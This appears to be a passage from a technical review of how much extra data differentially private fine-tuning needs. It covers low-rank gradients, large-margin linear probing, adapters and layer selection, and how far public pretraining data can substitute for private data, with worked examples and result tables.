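The error here is the squared length of the gradient on the training data, not the excess risk. A small gradient means that training has reached a point where the loss is nearly flat, but in a non-convex problem that point may be a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues bound the excess empirical risk only under an extra assumption that rules out flat points that are poor solutions.

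With r = 19 and the same ε and δ as before, reducing the squared gradient length to 0.1 takes about 150 examples if we ignore constants and logarithms of p. Including the theorem's constants and logarithms multiplies this number by several thousand.

Zhang and colleagues used DPZero to fine-tune OPT models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters on two classification tasks. At ε = 6, accuracy was at most 0.8 points lower than with the same method without privacy, and the drop did not clearly increase with model size. At ε = 2, the largest model lost 2.4 and 3.7 points on the two tasks and the smallest lost 1.4 and 1.6, although the uncertainty over three runs was about as large as these differences.

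The comparison also favours DPZero because the non-private zeroth-order method is weak. On RoBERTa with 355 million parameters at ε = 6, ordinary private training was more accurate than DPZero on four of six tasks.

These experiments did not measure r for language models. Zhang and colleagues instead point to studies of intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions fine-tuning needs to nearly match its usual performance (200 for RoBERTa, for example). A small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the other, because intrinsic dimension describes where a good solution can be found, while r limits the curvature at every parameter setting.

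### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, found that removing some of the noise outside the important directions made training much faster, which suggests that this noise does some harm. They treated each layer's gradient as a matrix. In a RoBERTa layer, its singular values fell rapidly before DP-SGD added noise and much more slowly afterwards. They then used random matrix theory to shrink the noisy singular values towards their likely original sizes. This step uses only gradients that are already private, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

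After 200 steps on the sentence-inference test, RoBERTa-base reached 71% accuracy with the correction and 41% without it. After 400 steps, the gap had narrowed to 80% against 77%. On two text-generation tasks with Qwen and Llama models of up to four billion parameters, the corrected version did at least as well as the uncorrected one in 49 of 50 comparisons after 50 steps. In these tests, noise in the unimportant directions mainly slowed training. This matters under differential privacy because extra steps require either more noise at each step or a larger ε.

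*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method that avoids adding most of this noise. The first stage fine-tunes privately for one pass over the data, records the parameters at intervals, and computes the main directions in which they moved. The second stage projects each example's gradient onto these directions and adds noise only there. The two stages share the privacy budget, so finding the directions uses up part of ε. The paper reports substantially higher accuracy than other private fine-tuning methods, which suggests that noise in the remaining directions still lowers DP-SGD's accuracy somewhat.

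Gradients can be concentrated in a few directions even when private training works badly. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) trained image classifiers from scratch with ε = 4. They measured the effective rank of a layer's gradient matrix, defined as the square of the sum of its singular values divided by the sum of their squares. In one layer, the effective rank was 6 before they added noise and 483 afterwards. Yet their best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset, was 50.3%.

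A low-rank gradient matrix at a single step is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' result, because the important directions could change from one step to the next. Low rank alone does not explain why fine-tuning succeeds. A pretrained model may also start closer to a good solution, and Li and colleagues' bound is proportional to this distance, D. When c = 1, halving D reduces the number of examples the privacy term requires by a factor of about 2.8.

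## Does training only a small part of the model reduce the data needed?

Training only a small part of a model adds less noise, but the frozen parts cannot adapt to the task. If the trained part is a linear classifier and the pretrained model already separates the classes well, the number of private examples needed does not depend on how many weights the classifier has. The theory is much weaker for adapters and for training a few chosen layers, and experiments have found both gains and losses.

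### Linear classifiers with a margin

The simplest method, linear probing, freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new last layer. Suppose a frozen language model turns each clinical note into 768 numbers, called features, that form a vector of length 1. The new layer is a half-space, which predicts one diagnosis if a weighted sum of the features is positive and another if it is negative.

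Half-spaces over the real numbers have no private learner in general, but they have one if the data has a margin. The data has margin γ if some half-space labels every example correctly and every example is at least γ from the half-space's boundary.

Nguyễn, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2019), in *Efficient Private Algorithms for Learning Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved that about 1/(αεγ²) examples are then enough under approximate privacy, up to logarithmic factors. Non-private learning takes about 1/(αγ²). Neither number depends on how many features there are. The private algorithm has three steps:

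1. Multiply every feature vector by a random matrix that reduces it to m numbers, where m is about 1/γ². Such a matrix almost preserves lengths and angles, so the examples very probably keep most of their margin. The choice of matrix doesn't use the data, so it costs no privacy.
2. Train a linear classifier on the shorter vectors with DP-SGD. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example at least γ inside the correct side and rises steadily from there, reaching 1 at the boundary.
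3. Use the same matrix to turn the m trained weights back into weights for the original features.

The usual error of DP-SGD is √m/(εn) times the steepness of the loss. Here √m and the steepness are both about 1/γ, so the error is about 1/(γ²εn). Solving for n gives the number of examples above.

With γ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this comes to 1,000 examples, whether there are 768 features or a hundred million. The data ratio is about 1/ε, so it is about 1 here and 10 at ε = 0.1. Nguyễn and colleagues also used a packing argument to show that pure privacy requires at least on the order of 1/(εγ²) examples for a fixed error, so no purely private method can improve the dependence on the margin.

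The algorithm requires γ in advance and a half-space that makes no mistakes. *Differentially Private Learning with Margin Guarantees* (Bassily, Mohri and Suresh, 2022) drops the second requirement. Its efficient algorithm has an error of at most the best achievable average hinge loss plus a term of order (1/γ)(1/√n + 1/√(εn)). In the same example, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 10,000 data points instead of 1,000. Another algorithm in the paper, based on the exponential mechanism, takes more computation but recovers the faster rate when some half-space fits the data with a margin. Both algorithms avoid the worst-case factor of √p partly because they don't force the final weights to stay within a bounded domain.

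The margin is also hard to measure privately, since one unusual patient can reduce it to zero. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning*, solved this by training privately for a range of possible margins and then choosing among the results privately. If removing k outliers would leave a margin of γ, the error is at most about

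1/(γ²εn) + k/(γn).

The bound holds for every possible set of outliers at once, so the learner never has to identify them. Each outlier counts 1/γ times in the error bound, where γ is the margin left after removing the outliers. If removing 0.1% of the notes leaves a margin of 0.1, the outliers add about one percentage point to the bound.

The same paper measured margins between two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using features from a pretrained vision transformer and a pretrained ResNet-50, an older type of network. The margin was zero on the full data, but removing about 0.1% of the images made the rest separable for both models. Removing more images increased the margin faster for the transformer than for ResNet-50. By this bound, training on the transformer's features should take fewer private examples.

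### When the features are nearly perfect

Late in the training of a deep classifier, the features of examples in the same class tend to gather around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. This is called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how a private linear classifier would behave if a pretrained model's features collapsed in this way on the private data.

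Suppose every note with the first diagnosis has the same feature vector u, and every note with the second has −u. In one step of private gradient descent, all n examples push the weights in the direction of u. As with low-rank data, only the noise in that direction can affect a prediction. The error is at most e^(−n²ρ/2), where ρ is another measure of privacy loss. With δ = 10^(−5), ρ = 0.021 is enough for ε = 1. By this bound, 22 examples are enough for an error of 1%, and only 30 for 0.01%.

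Real feature vectors differ from the ideal one for their class. Let s be the largest such difference in any coordinate. A new note then has small components in many other directions, and each picks up some noise. The feature vectors are also larger, so each can change the gradient more, and the algorithm has to add more noise. Wang and colleagues prove that the error bound still does not depend on p, the number of features, as long as s is at most about 1/√p.

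Above that level, the amount of data needed again depends on p. If s = 0.1 and the deviations in different coordinates are independent, the bound for 1% error rises from 22 examples to 183 with 768 features, and to about 2,100 with 10,000 features. Without privacy, the bound is only 10 examples even with 10,000 features. Under the same independence assumption, non-private learning tolerates a shift of about p^(−1/4). With 768 features, that is 0.19, compared with 0.036 for private learning.

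The median shift on CIFAR-10 was about 0.10 for a vision transformer with 768 features and about 0.20 for ResNet-50. Both shifts are above the level at which the theorem removes the dependence on p. But the condition is stricter than it needs to be, because s measures only the coordinate that shifts most. The theorem allows for a total shift of up to s√p, which is 2.8 for the transformer, although two vectors of length at most 1 cannot be more than 2 apart.

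Wang and colleagues then trained a private last layer on the transformer's features with ε = 2. They varied the number of features by sampling some of the coordinates or copying all of them, and accuracy hardly changed as the number grew. But copying is a weak test because it does not raise the rank of the data. In a more informative test, they added random noise to every coordinate of the test images' features. The private classifier became much less accurate as the number of features grew, while the non-private one was largely unaffected.

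Other changes to the features can do similar damage:

- **Deliberate changes to test examples:** an attacker who can choose the shift can line it up with the noise in the weights. The largest harmless shift then falls from about 1/√p to 1/p.
- **A constant offset:** adding the same vector to every training example makes no difference to the first non-private step if the two classes are equally large, because the offset cancels. Private training still has to add more noise, because each example's gradient is longer. Subtracting the average feature vector fixes this for balanced classes.

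Another remedy is to keep only the few directions in which the features vary most. In a test with ten classes and noisy features, keeping 10 directions worked best, and keeping 100 did not restore the accuracy. Wang and colleagues computed these directions from the private features without adding noise, so the test leaves out the noise that finding them privately would add. They suggest using public data for this step. They also expect collapse to be stronger when the new classes resemble those used in pretraining, and a hospital's diagnoses may not resemble them.

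### Gaussian inputs

Privacy can also require little extra data for linear classifiers without a margin, if the distribution of the inputs is known. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) studied inputs with p coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, with labels that can be arbitrarily noisy. Such inputs cannot all lie close to the boundary, as they do in the worst case for thresholds.

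One of their algorithms outputs a half-space whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best possible error, plus α. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

p/α² + p/(αε)

examples. With p = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, and constants set to one, the first term is 10,000 and privacy adds 1,000. In general, privacy costs at most a constant factor once ε is at least about α.

To reach an error within α of the best half-space's, rather than within a multiple of it, the algorithms first fit a polynomial to the labels. Its degree is of order 1/α², so it has about p^(O(1/α²)) terms. The amount of data needed is proportional to this number both with and without privacy, and the extra data needed for privacy is again no more than the non-private requirement once ε is at least about α. A version that may output any rule, not just a half-space, also works for log-concave distributions, a broad family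 that includes the Gaussian, but there ε has to be at least about √α.

"Free" here means needing no more data than known efficient algorithms without privacy, which already need an enormous amount. For p = 100 and α = 0.1, a polynomial of degree 100 has about 10^59 terms. A non-private learner with unlimited computing time would need only about p/α², or 10,000 examples. The results also don't apply directly to features from a pretrained model. If those features have collapsed, they form one cluster per class rather than a single Gaussian cloud.

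### Less noise, but less freedom

A linear classifier cannot correct features that miss something important about the task. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow changes throughout the model while training far fewer parameters. They freeze each chosen weight matrix and add the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 parameters, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 24,576. If the noise per parameter stays the same, the noise vector for that matrix is about one-fifth as long.

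*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) combined such methods with larger models and came close to non-private performance. But training fewer parameters also discards part of the gradient. *DP-SelFT*, which tests a method for choosing which layers to train, includes a bound that shows both effects. Let G be the squared length of the gradient on the p trained parameters, σ² the noise variance per parameter, η the step size and B a limit on the curvature of the loss. If clipping does not change the gradient, one step changes the expected loss by at most

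−ηG + (Bη²/2)(G + pσ²).

When the noise is large and the step size is the best possible, the guaranteed improvement is proportional to G²/p, where p is the number of trained parameters and G is the squared length of their gradient. Training only 4% of the parameters therefore improves the guarantee only if they account for more than 20% of the full gradient's squared length.

Even this estimate probably overstates the benefit, because the bound assumes that noise is equally harmful in every direction. If the loss is nearly flat in most directions, as the experiments in the previous section suggest, then freezing those directions helps little, while restricting the useful ones still reduces accuracy.

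The experimental evidence is mixed. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found good trade-offs between privacy and accuracy for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Prefix-tuning, which trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the model's input, lost much more accuracy. For image classifiers, Wang and colleagues cite one study in which training only the last layer was best and another in which training all the layers was sometimes better.

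Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, analysed training only the last layer (linear probing) and then the whole model (full fine-tuning). A new last layer starts random, so training it first may keep the early, noisy updates from disturbing useful features. Ke and colleagues derive a curve for dividing the privacy budget between the two phases, and note that full fine-tuning alone is not always most accurate.

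### Choosing which layers to train

Choosing the best layers by looking at the private data also uses up privacy. *DP-SelFT* limits this cost by making the choice on synthetic data:

1. A commercial language model writes many candidate texts from a general instruction, such as "write a movie review". Each private record votes for the most similar text. The method adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular texts, and labels them in a similar way. This uses ε = 0.3 of the budget.
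2. The method briefly trains different sets of layers on some of these texts and tests them on the rest. During this training, it disturbs the updates in the most harmful direction it can find, by about as much as the real privacy noise would.
3. It then fine-tunes the 15 most promising layers on the private data with the remaining budget.

The table shows average accuracy on four text classification tasks, with 1,024 private training records. The last column gives the better of two versions, with and without LoRA.

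| Model | ε | All parameters | LoRA | Attention layers only | *DP-SelFT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1 | 73.0% | 71.3% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 5 | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 10 | 75.1% | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| OPT-350M | 1 | 59.9% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 60.3% |
| OPT-350M | 5 | 65.0% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 67.3% |
| OPT-350M | 10 | 67.3% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

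LoRA helped RoBERTa-Large at ε = 10 but lowered OPT-350M's score by about seven points. On both models, LoRA did worse than training all the parameters at ε = 1, where the noise is strongest and training fewer parameters should help most. Choosing which layers to train beat the best alternative in every comparison, but by less than 2.5 points. The choice has to take noise into account. On one task at ε = 1, picking layers by how well they trained without noise gave 67.0%, compared with 76.3% for training all the parameters and 77.0% for the full selection method, which also accounts for noise.

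The set-up also includes 300 non-private "pre-fine-tuning" steps, which are compatible with the privacy guarantee only if they use no private data.

### Choosing directions instead of layers

The subspace method of Zheng and colleagues trains RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, in only 32 or 64 directions. At ε = 4, it reached 93.2% accuracy on SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, compared with 88.8% for LoRA and 95.1% for full training without privacy. It reached 86.8% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

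These results appear to rely on directions found without noise. When Zheng and colleagues used ε = 3 to find the directions and ε = 1 to train within them, accuracy fell to 78.9% on SST-2 and 35.8% on MNLI, where random guessing gives about 33%. This fully private version did worse than LoRA on all four tasks they tried.

The method works better when the directions come from public data. With directions from a different set of film reviews, it reached 90.1% on SST-2, about one point above the best adapter method. When the two datasets were swapped, it reached 90.9%, about two points above the best adapter method.

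The gap to full fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues report 33.5% accuracy on MNLI for private full fine-tuning at ε = 4. *DP-SelFT* reports 71.0% for the same model and task at ε = 5, with only 1,024 private records. The non-private steps may explain some of this difference, but Zheng and colleagues also used one learning rate for all the private baselines, which probably did not suit full fine-tuning.

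### Learning from rewards

A developer can also train adapters privately using rewards instead of example answers. If the private data consists of people's preferences between responses, the developer can train a reward model on it with differential privacy. Any later training that uses only that reward model causes no further privacy loss.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) considers a case with no reward model, where the problems are private. The language model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If the algorithm clipped each answer's gradient separately, a problem with eight answers could have eight times the permitted influence. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine the gradients from all the answers to a problem and clip the total once.

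Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained privately with rank-4 adapters at ε = 8, scored 2.7 points higher on MATH and 3.2 points higher on GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, than a control run without the reward signal. These gains were 85% and 90%, respectively, of those from non-private training. With as much noise as ε = 1 would require, accuracy on MATH fell by only about 0.6 points. Private fine-tuning on worked solutions produced no detectable improvement on either set.

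Privacy hurt performance more on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions on which the model had more left to learn. Private training kept only 45% of the non-private gain there. All the runs used small adapters, so they do not show whether training more of the model would have kept more of the gain.

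## How much private data can public pretraining replace?

In classification, a modest number of public examples can replace nearly all the extra data that privacy requires, if they come from the same distribution as the private data. In convex training problems, in the worst case, public data is either enough on its own or almost useless. Developers pretrain language models on text that differs from the private data, so the benefit also depends on what the two have in common.

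### Classification with a few public examples

In 2013, Beimel and colleagues introduced semi-private learning, in which the learner receives both public and private examples. The learner must be differentially private with respect to the private examples but may reveal anything about the public ones. For instance, some of a hospital's patients might agree to publish their measurements but not their diagnoses.

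Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, proved that about v/α public examples and v/α² private ones are enough for every class with VC dimension v, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers the agnostic case, for ε of at least about α. Agnostic learning takes about v/α² labelled examples even without privacy, so privacy adds little to the private requirement. The Littlestone dimension L no longer matters, the public examples do not need labels, and the guarantee is pure differential privacy. The method has three steps:

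1. List every way in which the class can label the public points. By Sauer's lemma, m points have at most about m^v labelings, even if the class is infinite.
2. For each labeling, keep one rule that produces it.
3. Use the exponential mechanism and the private examples to choose a rule from this finite list.

The method works because two rules that agree on every public point probably agree almost everywhere. If they disagreed on more than a fraction α of all inputs, a sample somewhat larger than 1/α would very likely contain a point where they differ. The method only has to detect that two rules disagree, which takes fewer points than the roughly 1/α² needed to estimate how often each pair disagrees. A learner that knew the input distribution exactly could privately learn every class with a finite v from roughly as many examples as it needs without privacy, and the public points substitute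 for that knowledge.

Thresholds on the real line have no private learner, so they make a good test. Let α = 0.01, and suppose 736 patients publish their readings. The learner considers only the cut-offs at those readings and one below them all, which makes 737 candidates. The chance that none of the published readings comes from the 0.5% of patients just below the best cut-off is 0.995^736, or 2.5%. Otherwise, some candidate differs from the best cut-off on at most 0.5% of patients.

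With ε = 1, the exponential mechanism then picks, with probability 97.5%, a candidate that makes fewer than 21 extra mistakes on the private sample compared with the best candidate. On 10,000 private records, 21 mistakes add 0.21 percentage points to the error rate. Sampling error is of order 1/√n, or one percentage point, so privacy adds less error than sampling does.

If the public examples had labels, about 1/α² = 10,000 of them would make the private data unnecessary. Semi-private learning needs only on the order of 1/α = 100 public examples, and they can be unlabeled.

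Alon and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. For every class with infinite L, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/α public examples, even if they have labels and the privacy is only approximate. The proof converts a learner that uses m public examples into one that uses none:

1. Mix the real private examples with dummy examples whose labels are coin tosses, so that only one example in 100m is real.
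2. A public sample of m examples from this mixture would contain nothing but dummies with probability at least 99%. The learner can therefore make up its own public sample.
3. Every rule mislabels half the dummies on average, so any excess error on the mixture must come from the real examples. If the excess error is α, the error on the real examples alone is at most 100mα.

For m below 1/(1600α), this error would be less than 1/16, which no private learner can guarantee for a class with infinite L. At α = 0.01, that limit is about 0.06 examples, so the figure of 100 is only an order of magnitude. The limit exceeds one example only when α is below about 0.0006.

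Under pure privacy, the same argument shows that every class either can be learned without public data or requires on the order of 1/α public examples.

### All or nothing in convex training

Public data is much less useful for training p parameters on a convex loss. Suppose m of the n examples are public, and all of them have labels and come from the same distribution. A developer then has two simple strategies:

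- **Discard the private examples** and train on the public ones without noise. The excess population risk is of order 1/√m.
- **Treat every example as private** and run DP-SGD on all n. The excess population risk is of order 1/√n + √(p log(1/δ))/(εn).

*Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* (Ullah, Menart and colleagues, 2024) proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm beats the better of these strategies by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof by Ullah and colleagues extends fingerprinting to public records. Privacy limits the model's correlation with each private record, and ordinary sampling limits its total correlation with the public records. With too few records of both kinds, the combined correlation is too small for the model to be accurate.

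Using only the public data is better once m exceeds about n²ε²/p. Ignoring constants and δ, if p = 10^8 and ε = 1, 100 public examples are worth as much as 100,000 private ones, and 10,000 public examples are worth as much as a million private ones. But if the hospital has 100,000 private notes and only ten public ones, the public notes hardly help.

A better algorithm can still improve the constants. Lowy and colleagues estimate an average by giving private records less weight than public ones, which lets them add less noise. In one of their examples, with 80 public records out of 10,000 and 100 coordinates, the two simple strategies are equally accurate and the weighted average has about half their squared error. Their formula allows no larger improvement when discarding the private data is the better of the two strategies. They also report that using the weighting in DP-SGD reduced test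 error on CIFAR-10 by 8–9% for logistic regression and by up to 18.9% for a neural network.

Reducing the loss on the training data itself is harder, because the private records are fixed and may not resemble the public ones. Under pure differential privacy, the lowest excess empirical risk is of order p/(εn) or the private share of the data, whichever is smaller. To reach an excess risk of 0.1 by discarding the private records, a developer would need about 90% of the data to be public.

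Unlabelled public data can help in a different way, by reducing the dimension in which private training takes place. Ullah and colleagues studied generalised linear models on a bounded domain, where private training normally cannot avoid the factor of √p. Their algorithm projects the private feature vectors onto the space spanned by the public ones and trains privately there. With m public vectors, this space has at most m dimensions, so the privacy error is about √m/(εn), where n now counts only the private examples. If m is about εn, the error is about 1/√(εn), whatever p is.

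About 400 private examples and 400 unlabelled public ones are enough for α = 0.1 and ε = 1, with constants set to one and logarithms ignored. This is consistent with the worst-case bound, because a developer with 400 labelled public examples could train on those alone. More unlabelled data cannot improve the rate, and substantially less makes it worse.

### Choosing a basin

The worst-case bounds do not rule out particular problems in which public and private data together achieve what neither can alone. Ganesh and colleagues constructed one to explain why public pretraining improves private training far more than it improves non-private training. They picture the loss of a neural network as a landscape with many basins, each roughly convex inside and some deeper than others. Training has to reach a good basin, then find the lowest point within it. Near the starting point, the gradient towards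 the best basin may be small, so the noise in DP-SGD can easily push the model into a worse one.

Their intuition comes from Steinke and Ullman's 2017 theorem on private selection. Each record contains one toss of each of D biased coins, and the algorithm has to find the k coins most likely to land heads. Without privacy, on the order of log D records are enough for any k. Approximate privacy requires at least on the order of √k · log D records, about ten times as many for k = 100, so an algorithm that has to make many choices at once needs more data to make them privately. For k = 1, the bound gives no gap, so choosing one basin from a list privately does not necessarily require more data.

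The construction by Ganesh and colleagues therefore makes the basin hard to find by hiding it among many dimensions. It has a large group of q⁴ parameters and a small group of q parameters, where q is any whole number. For q = 100, the groups have 10^8 and 100 parameters. Each record has one value for every parameter, and the loss is

ℓ₁ + q · g · ℓ₂.

Here ℓ₁ grows with the squared distance between the large group and the record's values, and ℓ₂ does the same for the small group. The factor g depends only on the large group. It is 1 inside the basin, a shell of points at a certain distance from the origin that contains the best setting of the large group. Outside the basin, g falls to 0, and the small group then has no effect on the loss. Since ℓ₂ is never positive, its contribution inside the basin can't raise the loss.

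Suppose there are q = 100 public examples and q² = 10,000 private ones, with ε = 1 and constants set to one:

- **Private data alone fails on the large group.** The squared error of a private average is about p/(ε²n²), which here is 10^8/10,000² = 1.
- **Public data alone fails on the small group.** The squared error of an average over 100 records is about 1/100, but the loss multiplies it by 100.
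- **Public data followed by private data succeeds.** One gradient step on the public examples brings the large group into the basin, with an error of about 1/100. DP-SGD then fits the small group with a squared error of about 1/10,000, which the loss multiplies to 1/100.

In the last case, DP-SGD also adds noise to the large group. The construction gives the small group's values such a tiny scale that DP-SGD can fit them without this noise pushing the large group out of the basin.

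Without public data, reducing the large group's error to 1/100 would take at least 100,000 private examples. The 100 public examples therefore replace at least 90,000 private ones. But 10,000 public examples from the same distribution would make the private data unnecessary, so combining the two helps only when public data is scarce or comes from a different distribution.

In a second version of the theorem, the public records contain no information about the small group, for example because those values are all zero. No amount of public data is then enough alone, but pretraining followed by private training still succeeds. This is closer to how developers train language models, although the theorem lets the public and private data differ only on the small group, which private training can learn from relatively little data.

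### Tests of the basin hypothesis

Ganesh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on CIFAR-10 by treating 2,000 images as public and 58,000 as private. They allowed 200 passes over the public images and varied how many came before private training and how many came after. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before private training, though passes beyond the first 100 added little. The result was the same with 20,000 public images from CINIC-10, a related dataset.

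Training repeatedly on 2,000 images at the end could also do harm by overfitting, so the effect of data order is not clear evidence for basins. Another of their tests avoids this problem by using only private data and reducing the noise in either the first pass or the last. Accuracy was higher when the noise was reduced in the first pass, by 0.4 percentage points at ε = 1, 1.6 at ε = 3 and 2.0 at ε = 8. The difference at ε = 1 is about the size of the uncertainty, but the others suggest that noise does more harm early in training. For convex losses, however, earlier research found that it is better to reduce the noise towards the end.

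They also looked for basins directly with a speech recognition model and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. They trained three versions of the model:

- one without privacy on all the data;
- one with privacy from the start, on 90% of the data;
- one without privacy on the remaining 10%, followed by private training on the 90%.

Both private versions had ε = 9.8. The researchers then measured the loss at points between the three sets of parameters. The pretrained version lay in the same basin as the non-private one, at a distance of 671. The version trained privately from the start was 1,738 away from the non-private one, and a ridge of higher loss separated it from the other two.

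This fits the hypothesis, but the test did not include a second non-private model with a different random start. A ridge might also separate two non-private models, and then it would not be a sign of damage from privacy. The measurements also used only 128 recordings, and the public data came from the same collection as the private data.

### When public and private data differ

A hospital's notes differ from web text. Theoretical results for such cases are encouraging if the difference lies in a few directions that public data can identify, and discouraging if it could lie in any direction.

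For classification with unlabelled public data, *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data* (2024) shows that learning still works if no kind of input is more than σ times as common in the private data as in the public data. In the threshold example, σ = 5 would raise the number of public readings from 736 to about 3,700, because a stretch with 0.5% of the private patients might contain only 0.1% of the public ones. A larger mismatch than expected reduces accuracy but doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

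Setlur, Thaker and Ullman (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Public-Private Learning under Distribution Shift*, asked whether a very large public dataset could help when its distribution is slightly wrong. They considered vectors of p measurements, each with a variance of 1, whose public and private averages may differ by a distance of up to τ. The aim is to estimate the private average to within α. If τ is well below α, the two datasets are interchangeable, and again either the public data is sufficient alone or the total must be large enough for a fully private method. If τ is above about α, the private data has to meet the whole requirement of order

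p/α² + p/(αε).

With p = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and constants set to one, that is 11,000 private records. If the public records come from another population whose averages may differ by τ = 0.2 in an unknown direction, the task still requires on the order of 11,000 private records, even with a billion public ones. Public data can locate the private average only to within τ, and finding the remaining difference is another estimation problem in p dimensions. Setlur and colleagues proved the same for linear regression when the public and private coefficients differ.

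Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by assuming that the tasks share a structure. In their model, the public data comes from many regression tasks whose coefficients differ but all lie in one k-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional space. The private task's coefficients lie in the same subspace and may otherwise be completely different. The learner estimates the subspace from the public data, projects the private records into it, and runs private regression there. For an excess risk of α, in addition to any error in the subspace, it needs about

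k/α + k/(ε√α)

private examples, without constants and logarithms. Without the subspace, p would replace k. With p = 1,000, k = 10, α = 0.01 and ε = 1, the requirement falls from 110,000 private examples to 1,100.

This requires much more public data than it saves in private data. Estimating the subspace to within γ takes about pk²/γ² public examples, or ten million for γ = 0.1, and the public tasks must be varied enough to cover every direction in the subspace. An error of γ also adds about γ² to the excess risk, and more private data cannot remove this term as long as the learner stays within the estimated subspace.

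Many earlier experiments could not test how well pretraining works when the public and private data differ greatly. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that all ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear in ImageNet, a common source of pretraining images. Thaker and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which CLIP, a model pretrained on two billion captioned images, did badly without further training. PCam contains images of lymph node tissue, with or without tumours, while fMoW and RESISC45 contain satellite images. The table shows accuracy without differential privacy.

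| Training | PCam (2 classes) | fMoW (62 classes) | RESISC45 (45 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 51.2% | 1.6% | 56.3% |
| From scratch | 78.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Pretraining, then a new last layer | 83.5% | 42.1% | 91.7% |
| Pretraining, then all parameters | 82.5% | 58.2% | 93.6% |

With differential privacy at ε between 0.3 and 5, starting from the pretrained model beat training from scratch on all three tasks. The largest improvement was 67%, but PCam improved by at most 4%. Training only the last layer worked better than training all the parameters, even on fMoW, where it had been much worse without privacy.

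These tasks may be closer to the pretraining data than the top row suggests. Only 0.03% of the two billion pretraining images are satellite images, but that is still 600,000. The high accuracy on RESISC45 with a new last layer suggests that the pretrained features already separated most of its classes, and that the model mainly lacked the right labels.

Too large a shift can make the pretrained features a poor starting point. Xu and Chen analysed a two-layer network pretrained on one dataset and privately fine-tuned on a rotated version of it. Their upper bound on the final loss rises with the angle of rotation. At a large enough angle, the pretrained network starts with a higher loss than a random one, and they conclude that pretraining can then be worse than starting from scratch. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that such harm occurs. In their experiments with ε =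 3, accuracy after private fine-tuning fell as follows:

| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

The larger ResNet-18 was by far the best model without rotation, when the private data matched the pretraining data, but the worst at 45° and beyond. The comparison doesn't include a network trained from scratch on the same rotated images, so the drop shows that the benefit of pretraining shrinks, but not that pretraining becomes harmful.

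### Which conditions a web-pretrained language model meets

Web text easily meets the requirement for a large and varied public dataset, but its distribution differs from that of a hospital's notes, which contain abbreviations and templates that are rare online. The ratio σ could be enormous, and it is infinite for any kind of note that never appears on the web. The theorems by Lowy and colleagues and Ullah and colleagues assume matching distributions, and their main results on training also assume a convex loss, so they don't show whether a language model would gain much from public data. All these results assume the public data needs no protection, which is doubtful for some web text.

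The basin hypothesis does not require a convex loss, and a model that already writes fluent English has plausibly reached a good basin for writing clinical notes. But the tests used image and speech models, and their public data was much more similar to the private data than web text is to a hospital's notes.

A shared representation is probably the most realistic of the assumptions. Grammar, general medical vocabulary and common ways of reasoning appear both on the web and in the notes. Li and colleagues found that gradients are concentrated during fine-tuning, which is consistent with a shared representation but does not show that the public and private tasks share one linear subspace.

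The assumption fails for facts that appear only in the private data. If no public text contains the new clinic's code or any hint of it, the minimum of seven notes at ε = 1 still applies, however much web text the model was trained on.

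## How much more data does private fine-tuning need in experiments?

Measuring the data ratio requires learning curves with and without privacy, which show how many examples each method needs to reach the same accuracy. Most papers on private fine-tuning report only each method's accuracy at one dataset size. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues, 2023) measured the ratio for pretrained image classifiers and found it was about 4 to 8 at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 at ε = 1. Comparable curves for language models are scarce, even among papers from 2025 and 2026.

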